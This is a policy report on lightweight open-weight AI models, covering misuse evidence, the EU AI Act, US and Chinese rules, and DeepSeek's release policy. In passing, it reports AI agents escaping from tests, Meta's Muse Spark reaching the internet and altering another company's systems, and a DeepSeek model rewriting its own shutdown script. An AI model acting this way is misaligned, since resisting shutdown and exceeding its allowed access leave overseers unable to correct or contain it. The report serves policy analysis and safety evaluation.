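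Defenders would need open models less if closed developers could verify a victim within minutes and relax their filters. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, does not consider asking for an exception an adequate backup plan and recommends having a tested model ready. Even with fast verification, self-hosting would still keep stolen data private. But if verified access worked well, restrictions on the most capable open models would hurt defenders less than the Hugging Face case suggests.

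### Why incident counts mislead

The following table sets out the main cases and how each came to light. "Unknown" means that nobody has publicly identified the model.

| Case | Open weights | Small | Self-hosted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | Yes | Yes | No | Ukrainian officials examined the malware |
| PromptLock (prototype) | Yes | Yes | Yes | ESET found a sample |
| Child-abuse imagery | Often | Often | Often | Analysts found images and read offenders' forums |
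| Hacker in China | Yes | Probably not | No | The agent exposed the hacker's files by mistake |
| Attack on Taiwan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A security company analysed a recovered archive |
| Espionage with Claude | No | Size not public | No | Anthropic detected it |
| Attacks on 14 companies | No | Size not public | No | Researchers received the hacker's files |
| Hugging Face breach | No | Size not public | By the developer | The victim detected it |

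Apart from the imagery, the table has no confirmed harm from a self-hosted model. It would be a mistake to conclude that such harm hardly ever happens, because the number of public cases depends on two things:

public cases = actual cases × share of cases that become public

Suppose there are 40 public cases of misuse with closed models and four with self-hosted ones. If 20% of closed-model misuse becomes public, there were 200 cases in total. If 1% of self-hosted misuse becomes public, there were 400, but if 5% does, there were 80. Nobody knows either percentage, so the public record is compatible with either kind of misuse being more common.

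Even if no cases were public, many could still have occurred. If each crime involving a self-hosted model has a 1% chance of becoming public, the probability that 100 such crimes all stay hidden is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The share is probably lower for self-hosted models. Anthropic can search its own records, and it has published a study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware. Nobody holds equivalent records for models on private machines. An attacker could also use one of the many Ollama servers that their owners have left open, and any trail would then lead first to the server's owner.

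The hidden cases may also be worse than average. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The attackers researchers catch through an exposed server are probably among the more careless.

The providers' own reports are selective in a different way. Anthropic says that its published cases are notable rather than typical, and providers also promote their monitoring when they describe how they caught spies. Readers can't infer from these reports how common misuse is, even on Claude.

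Still, the detection bias does not show that self-hosted misuse is widespread. Researchers learned about both the hacker in China and the attacks on 14 companies from the hackers' own files, which could have revealed a self-hosted model as easily as a hosted one. In both cases, the hackers had relied mainly on hosted models. Two cases are too few to generalise from, but they fit the evidence that most people find hosted services more convenient.

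### What data could settle the question

Finding more attackers' exposed files would help show how common self-hosted models are among attackers, if researchers recorded the same facts each time. If researchers found 30 sets of files and none contained a self-hosted model, the true share of such attackers with one would probably be below 10%. The estimate would still cover only attackers careless enough to expose their files.

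Police could reduce that problem by checking a random sample of the computers they seize in fraud and hacking cases. Model weights are large files, so investigators can usually find them unless the owner has deleted or encrypted them. Records of when the owner used the model would also help. For abuse imagery, investigators can sometimes find the model's name in data stored with a picture, although offenders can often remove that data.

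Companies that host open models, like the one that handled LAMEHUG's requests, could publish misuse reports, as Anthropic does. These reports would not cover models run on private machines, but they would show whether people misuse the same open models more often than closed ones when a provider can monitor use.

Researchers could also compare crime before and after the release of a capable small model. The surge in abuse videos in 2025 suggests that such a release might increase crime, but the charity would need to keep its search effort constant to measure the effect. Researchers would also need to track a similar crime that the model does not make easier, because crime can rise for unrelated reasons.

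None of these counts would measure how much risk self-hosting adds. Chat records on a seized computer might help, for instance if they showed that someone turned to a local model only after a provider closed their account.

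## Laws: how thresholds, exemptions and reviews treat cheap open models

Most AI laws put duties on companies that train large models or sell access to them. Such a company has an office, revenue to pay fines, and servers that inspectors can ask to examine. A lightweight open-weight model also has a developer, but once the weights are public, thousands of people, many of them private individuals, may copy, alter and run it.

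### The EU's compute threshold

Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duties depend largely on how much computation it used to train the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and the model can generate language, images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about that much, so most lightweight language models qualify. Their developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

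Stricter duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Above that threshold, the law presumes that a model is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk," meaning that it could do harm that affects the whole EU market. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard against theft. It can avoid these duties if it persuades the Commission that the model is less capable than its compute suggests.

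Training compute is easy to estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters used for that token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
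| Dense 32-billion-parameter model (example) | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3, if trained on as many tokens as Inkling | 104 billion | 45 trillion (assumed) | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |

The 32-billion-parameter model is just under the threshold, and its developer would have to train it on 52 trillion tokens to cross it. Even when trained on 45 trillion tokens, as Inkling was, a dense model reaches the threshold only at about 37 billion parameters. Nearly all models that fit on one graphics card are therefore not presumed to pose systemic risk.

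DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of the compute at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, told Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier abilities with less compute. He said the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, can also classify models by their capabilities.

The Commission could in principle use this power to designate a small model, but only if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A lightweight model a year behind them will rarely qualify on capabilities, even if it can do things that made last year's best models seem dangerous.

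### What the open-source exemption covers

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to write the technical documentation or the information for other companies, and those outside the EU do not need a representative there. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, and the licence must let anyone use, change and share the model without payment. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify because its licence requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

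The exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training data summary. The developer of an open 32-billion-parameter model must therefore tell the public what kind of material it trained the model on, but these rules don't require it to check whether the model could help someone attack a hospital's network.

The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, but some of the extra duties suit open weights poorly. Protecting the weights from theft makes little sense once the developer has published them, and a developer cannot track incidents on machines it has no access to. The EU's voluntary code of practice takes account of this. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the code encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model.

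### People who modify a model

The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a downloaded model as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, that person has to document only the changes and the new training data.

For the 32-billion-parameter example, the limit is a third of the original compute, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning a model of that size on R1's outputs, as DeepSeek did, would take around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the limit. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes much less compute than that. A person who publishes an uncensored copy of an open model therefore takes on none of a provider's duties.

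Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. In that case, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. If the developer of the example model kept its compute secret, the limit for everyone who modified it would fall about seventyfold, to 3.3 × 10²². DeepSeek's method would still use much less compute than that.

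The guidelines spare thousands of small firms paperwork for harmless changes, as the Commission intended. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Technology's Legal Edge reports that institutions have fine-tuned open-weight models on fairly small datasets and quickly made material changes to what the models could do. Several people can also improve a model in turn, each staying well below the compute limit. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could eventually take a different view.

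### Distillation, reasoning and the case for a threshold

Distillation weakens the link between a model's training compute and its ability. The Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but does not mention the compute used to train the model that generated it. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens of examples for R1's small models took roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, excluding discarded attempts. DeepSeek had already used about ten thousand times as much to train R1's base model, and none of that has to be included in a distilled model's total.

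Reasoning adds computation after training, on the user's machine, and this computation does not count towards the threshold. gpt-oss-20b does far better at mathematics on its high reasoning setting than on its low one, although its training compute is the same in both.

The threshold also covers models that are no longer exceptional. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) predicted that tens of models would pass it within months, and artificialintelligenceact.eu cites estimates of hundreds within a few years. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany want a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. Bengio also supports revising the threshold and letting developers contest the presumption.

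The AI Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary (ai-act-law.eu). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but by April the Commission had not committed to a change. No single threshold would solve both problems, because raising it would leave distilled models even further below it and lowering it would bring in many more ordinary models.

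There are still good reasons to keep some compute threshold. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Compute is also a rough guide to who can afford to comply. At $2 per GPU-hour and 400 trillion operations a second, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, and a company that has spent that much can probably pay for safety tests. Good small reasoning models have also mostly come from good large ones, so testing a large model can give early warning of what smaller models derived from it may learn. This works only if the large model is above the threshold, which DeepSeek-V3 was not.

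Regulators could instead measure a model's ability directly. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, proposes combining scores from tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond into a single measure, with statistical weights for each test. That would catch a high-scoring distilled model however cheaply its developer had trained it. But developers could deliberately make a model score badly to stay below the threshold, and general tests are weak evidence of what a model can do in hacking or biology. Regulators could still use compute to decide which models to test first, as long as they did not treat a low figure as proof of safety.

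### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and lists them in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office can demand information, examine a model, require a developer to reduce risks and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled, although it prefers to start with informal talks. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

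A recall has little effect on an open model, because existing copies keep working. A foreign laboratory that gives its weights away and sells nothing in Europe may also have little reason to pay the fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Requests about safety went to developers of the most advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The news site Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients. Developers of open models must also publish these summaries, so they could receive such requests even when their models are small.

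On safety, the Commission has focused on the largest closed developers. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that officials had learned of some cases from the press and said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If a similar incident happened on a privately owned machine, the AI Office would have nobody to question.

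Staff numbers also limit what officials can monitor. The AI Office was adding 38 people when enforcement began, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the companies they would monitor. A think-tank report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

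Open weights let officials test a model without its developer's cooperation. LB.ua, citing Politico, reported in October that the European Commission's research centre was evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers, with no special access or licence. The EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing several. These tests could give the Commission grounds to designate a model that its compute threshold does not cover.

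### A ban that does not depend on compute

A newer EU rule applies to the kind of misuse with the strongest evidence. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to generate such material, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification.

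The prohibition applies to models regardless of size, so it can cover an image generator that runs on a home computer. It also gives developers a reason to clean their training data, which still protects people after the model is released.

The phrase "without significant technical modification" will matter most for open models. Suppose a developer trains an image generator to refuse requests for illegal images, and an offender removes the refusals with a short program. Courts will have to decide whether that is a significant modification. If it is, the developer may have done enough; otherwise, developers may have to use safeguards that resist tampering, and hardly any good ones exist yet. The customised models that offenders trade on the dark web are a simpler legal case because they are made to produce illegal images, but the police still have to find the people who make them.

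### The American review of closed models

The United States has chosen a voluntary federal review. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. It also let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, states that the relevant section does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

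The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework that followed does. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the White House had defined a covered model as closed-source, and that the framework would not restrict open models after their release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Companies with less advanced systems also seemed likely to be left out, so a lightweight open model would probably fall outside the review for both reasons.

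Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part in meetings on the framework. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes the exclusion of open models partly to a campaign by Nvidia and start-ups against proposals to restrict Chinese models. He thinks they won more than they needed. He agrees that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from safety tests.

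His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the framework, the government would have had a reason to review the closed model but not its open successor, even though only the closed model could be corrected after release.

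An open model can go through such a review because its weights are private until the developer publishes them. Outsiders tested both Inkling 2 Small and Kimi K3 before their weights were published. An open developer would lose some sales and publicity by waiting thirty days, but a closed developer would lose the same.

Excluding open models from the review matters less because the review is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that even for closed models, developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

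### The industry letter

The campaign's main document is a three-page letter of 24 July 2026, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, and they ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from the unlawful copying of closed models.

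Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. By 3 August, the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had grown to more than 270 names, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

The signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms." However, few cases of harm from self-hosted models may ever become public, so a government that waits for proof could act too late. Tests before release avoid this problem, though they measure what a model could do rather than how people will use it.

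Dario Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website. He opposes a ban on Chinese open models because it would bind legitimate American businesses, while the people he worries about would ignore it. He wants compulsory safety tests, with an exemption for less capable models. Lightweight models would stay exempt for longer if the cut-off rose as frontier models improved. He also proposes tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation.

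### Bills and state laws

In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service pointed to two proposals in Congress that could make testing compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 outlines transparency rules and security tests for frontier models. Lightweight models are more likely to fall under the civil rights bill, because it concerns the use of algorithms in decisions such as hiring and lending. Unfairly rejecting a job applicant does the same harm whatever the size of the model used.

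California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

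SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it. But its training-compute threshold is ten times the EU's. The 32-billion-parameter example used about a fourteenth of the compute in SB 53's threshold, and even Kimi K3 would fall well below it on the estimate above. The law therefore mainly covers the few companies with the largest training budgets. It may still produce useful information about small models, because those companies will usually be the first to report a new danger that cheaper models later share.

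### The limits of export controls

Export controls can be powerful when a company hosts its own model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

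Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they apply at the right points in the supply chain, which do not include published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights, but it exempted weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

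Chip controls apply earlier, when a developer needs thousands of chips to train a large model. Amodei considers these controls the most direct way to hold back Chinese developers, whose models are otherwise beyond the reach of American law. They limit small models much less, because distillation needs so few chips that a developer can rent them in many countries for a few thousand dollars. Chip controls might delay the next strong teacher model, but they cannot withdraw those already public.

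The US government has also considered punishing individual companies. In July, a White House official who accused Moonshot of distillation also alleged that it had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. A Moonshot executive had already denied the distillation claim. The Treasury secretary then raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. According to ComplexDiscovery, the Entity List would mainly limit what Moonshot could buy, while sanctions could stop Americans from doing business with it. Either might discourage American firms from using its models, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

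### China's binding rules

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which apply to both open and closed models. According to the Centre for Future Generations, they deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the unexpected abilities of advanced models.

The measures cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop a model or use it internally without offering it to the Chinese public.

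If Alibaba publishes a new Qwen model, a start-up that builds a public chatbot on it has to control what the chatbot says, and officials can shut the service down. The measures do not cover a factory that uses the same model to sort its maintenance records, or somebody abroad who downloads it. Most people use chatbots through an app, so the Chinese state can encourage open releases and still control most of the chatbot output its citizens see.

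Much like the other countries' laws, China's rules can curb misuse of a public service that has an operator, but not of a model someone runs privately. Framework 2.0 is guidance and did not close that gap. Chinese authorities can also put pressure on domestic developers and on ModelScope, the Chinese download site, and may do so if Beijing adopts the security reviews for advanced models that Cheung and Wang expect.

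### Where a rule can act

A model passes through several hands between training and use, and a rule can apply to any of them.

| Point | What a rule can require | Main weakness for lightweight models |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Safety tests and filtered training data before release | The developer may be abroad or below the threshold |
| Model-hosting site | Removing dangerous models, checking who downloads them | People can share small files in other ways |
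| Cloud company | Identifying customers, closing accounts | The user doesn't need a cloud |
| Deployer (an organisation that uses the model) | Testing, keeping records, human supervision | Criminals will not comply |
| User | Penalties for causing harm | Police have to discover the crime |

Fewer of these points of intervention work for smaller models. Running Kimi K3 requires a 1.56-terabyte download, which takes about a day and a half at 100 megabits a second, and usually rented chips, so the hosting site and the cloud company can both intervene. A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is a 16 GB file that downloads in about 20 minutes at that speed and runs at home, so after the download only criminal law applies to the user.

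MacCarthy would ban models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This would make a dangerous model harder to find and keep it away from ordinary businesses. The ban would work best if the model failed its test before release. Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that after release, copies spread through mirror sites and file-sharing networks.

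Hosting sites could also take down copies of models whose refusals have already been removed. Thousands are freely available on Hugging Face. Supporters say these copies help researchers study how models behave, but in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, ethics professor Catherine Flick says she isn't convinced. A competent researcher can remove a model's refusals in minutes, so taking down the ready-made copies would do little harm to research. A competent criminal could do the same, but the takedowns would make it harder for people who only know how to download a model.

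The Centre for Future Generations suggests two further controls. For the most capable models, developers could give the weights only to verified researchers, as some medical databases do with patients' data. This is workable for a few laboratories, but restricting downloads removes the openness that small firms value. Governments could also protect the specialised data needed to train a model for a dangerous purpose. In biology, such data is often harder to obtain than the model itself, so this could work even against someone using a capable small model unsupervised. It offers less protection against fraud or ordinary hacking, because the material for those is easy to find.

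Rules for deployers address a different kind of harm. The EU's requirements for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, will apply whatever the size of the model and whether or not its weights are public. The EU has postponed most of these requirements until December 2027. They suit organisations, such as banks and hospitals, that want to use cheap open models properly, and most deployers probably do.

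### Objections and replies

Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, compares an AI regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the American licensing office notorious for its queues. He argues that a regulator would create long waits for approval and put American companies at a disadvantage against China, where he expects no similar constraints.

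The delay and expense of safety assessments burden small developers most. Suppose a full assessment costs $500,000. That is under 4% of the cost of a $14 million training run, but more than 150 times the $3,000 it might cost to distil a small model. Requiring the same assessment for every fine-tuned model would end most amateur and academic work. A threshold that exempts small models avoids this but misses some that should be tested. Regulators would miss fewer if they gave small models a cheap automatic check and required a full assessment only for those that did unexpectedly well in hacking or biology.

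Other critics suspect that safety rules suit the companies asking for them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel." Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American laboratories called for a slower pace just as Chinese open models were undercutting their prices. Both still think the companies' safety concerns are at least partly sincere.

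Suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI are acting out of self-interest is a good reason not to let them write the tests, but it doesn't show that tests are unnecessary. Supporters of open weights have interests too, since Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face all gain if open AI spreads, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. A rule is less open to this suspicion if independent testers apply the same standard to open and closed models and publish their methods.

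Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a bargain to address the conflict of interest. The leading laboratories want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. To get it, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would increase both competition and testing. It would also increase the number of capable models that cannot be recalled, so the public would depend heavily on the quality of those evaluations.

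A more technical objection is that tests are pointless for open models, because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. But testers can remove the safeguards first and measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. This is a better reply than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also remove closed models' safeguards, through fine-tuning for example. That is true, but a closed model's provider can see them doing it.

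The hardest objection to banning a dangerous model is that the ban couldn't be enforced abroad. The technology writer Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy compares this with the claim that gun laws disarm only the innocent, and replies that governments enforce many laws that some people break. But files are easier to copy than guns, so child-abuse imagery is a closer comparison. The law makes it riskier to hold and drives it off ordinary websites, but a determined offender can still find it. A ban on a dangerous model might achieve about as much, which would be worthwhile against careless or unskilled people but nearly useless against a foreign intelligence service.

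MacCarthy proposes making safety tests a condition of selling in the American market and seeking an agreement with China. The market condition would influence companies like Moonshot, which earns money from its hosted service, more than a group that gives its weights away and sells nothing. An agreement could cover both if each government applied it to its own developers. Amodei also thinks that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because a pandemic would harm China too. Chinese regulators already advise developers to keep weapons material out of their training data, so the two governments could begin by making that advice compulsory and checking that developers follow it.

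## Developers' release rules: when weights are published or held back

For most lightweight models, the developer, not the law, decides whether to publish the weights, and few Chinese developers have explained how they decide. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) presents the policy as China's first of its kind designed for open-weight releases. By the next day the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), although users had saved copies. It is therefore uncertain whether DeepSeek will keep the policy in this form.

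### DeepSeek's risk areas and levels

DeepSeek intends to keep publishing weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that the company usually sees its decision as through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, rather than whether to release it. DeepSeek therefore approves hosting and downloads separately, so a model approved for use on its website may never be released for download.

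It assesses each model in four areas:

- large-scale cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons, at every stage from design to use
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model

赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that in each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. A model's tendencies matter a great deal for loss of control, because it might act dangerously without being asked, but less for misuse of a downloaded model, because the user can train it to comply.

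Before publishing weights, DeepSeek repeats the tests with the filters on its own servers switched off. When Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model in November, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% with them. But switching off the filters doesn't remove the refusals trained into the weights. To measure the worst case, DeepSeek would also have to train the model to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

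DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. The result is one of three levels, which TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews both describe.

| Level | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
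| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, and approval by the company's ethics committee, which also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | As for L2, and the red-line analysis must find a sufficient safety margin |

DeepSeek's red lines mark levels of risk that it will not accept. They are based on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines red lines by where the model runs, who might cause the harm and what the model enables that person to do. For example, one red line might be a model on a private machine that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The analysis estimates how close the model comes to that situation with safeguards in place.

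If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can postpone the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

### A model that leads in one area

Suppose a developer trains a model that is unremarkable overall but unusually good at biology, perhaps because a drug company paid for extra training. The scores below are invented, and higher scores mean greater dangerous ability.

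| Test | New model | Best open model | Best closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 40 | 55 | 80 | L1 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 78 | 60 | 75 | L3 |
| Manipulation | 50 | 58 | 70 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 50 | 72 | L1 |

DeepSeek grades each of the four areas separately, and reaching L3 in any one of them blocks publication unless the company can document a safety margin. A rule that used averages would put the new model at L1, because it averages 53 across the four areas and the best open models average 56. Grading each area separately is sensible, because a model that is bad at hacking could still help someone make a weapon.

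DeepSeek could still offer this model online, with filters on biology questions, if it passed the separate assessment for hosting. To publish the weights more easily, the company would have to make the model worse at biology. A score of 65 would bring it down to L2, and anything under 60 to L1. Lowering the score would probably take an expensive new training run without the specialised material. Training the model to refuse biology questions should not count, so the test has to measure the model's underlying knowledge as well as its responses.

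### A series of small steps

DeepSeek applies the idea of marginal risk, the risk a release adds, by comparing each model with what people can already download. An L1 release cannot raise the highest ability available in open models, because a stronger open model is already public. An L2 release can raise it, and later models are then compared with that release.

Whenever marginal risk is used, small increases can add up to a large one. For example, if the best open model scores 60 in hacking and each new model scores five points more than the last, open models reach 95 after seven releases, just short of a red line at 100.

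The red-line analysis can stop this because the red line does not depend on the previous release. If DeepSeek insisted on a margin of 15 points, it would publish the model that scored 85 and hold back the one that scored 90. This works only if the red line and the margin stay fixed. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews. It will also review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. A committee that accepted a score of 85 may find it hard to explain a few months later why 90 is too dangerous, especially if the tests aren't precise enough to reliably distinguish the two.

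A model's level can also drop as other companies' models improve. A model that scores 85 is at L3 when the best closed model scores 80, but drops to L2 once a closed model reaches 95. At L2, the committee must still carry out a red-line analysis and find the remaining risk acceptable, but the rules no longer explicitly require a documented margin.

The rules leave a bigger gap when a competitor is careless. If another company published a model that scored 105, beyond DeepSeek's red line, a DeepSeek model that scored 100 would count as L1 and need no red-line analysis. That is correct on a strict view of marginal risk, since the more dangerous model is already public. But DeepSeek's model might still add risk if it were cheaper to run, easier to install or still available after hosting sites had taken the first one down.

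DeepSeek has a partial answer to these problems. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists five things that DeepSeek's assessors must record for each danger: severity, likelihood, uncertainty, marginal contribution and cumulative contribution. If they measured the cumulative contribution from a fixed date, such as the start of 2026, they would record the seven steps as a rise of 35 points, but someone would still have to decide whether that was too much.

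### Who decides that the margin is large enough

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, with a chair and two deputies. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and 刘 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company invites outside experts when it thinks they are necessary. So some of the people who judge a release may have built the model or be responsible for its success. However, DeepSeek separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them, which should make it harder for a product manager to influence the tests.

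DeepSeek promises that every release will come with a model card summarising the results, including any outside tests, and explaining why it decided to publish. It does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, so readers could learn that the committee found the margin sufficient without being able to check how it reached that conclusion.

DeepSeek's record gives some reason for doubt. The documentation for its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, did not mention any safety tests before release, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out, though the company may have run tests without publishing the results. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. More broadly, nine leading Chinese developers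 had published safety test results for only 3.6% of the 857 models they had released by October 2026, according to SemiAnalysis.

But DeepSeek has also begun to use outside evaluators. It commissioned Concordia's November tests, and Concordia published the unflattering shutdown result. Requiring a similar outside report before the committee can approve an L3 release would be a modest addition to this practice and would make the policy much more credible. The policy is currently voluntary, and 刘 doubts that companies will follow such promises strictly when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

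### How other developers decide

Most other developers' published safety policies start from the harm a model could do, not from the abilities of existing models. The evaluation organisation METR compared twelve such policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One element they share is a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer believes would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. The threshold doesn't rise just because a competitor releases a stronger model, but a developer who considers only the threshold might hold back a model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

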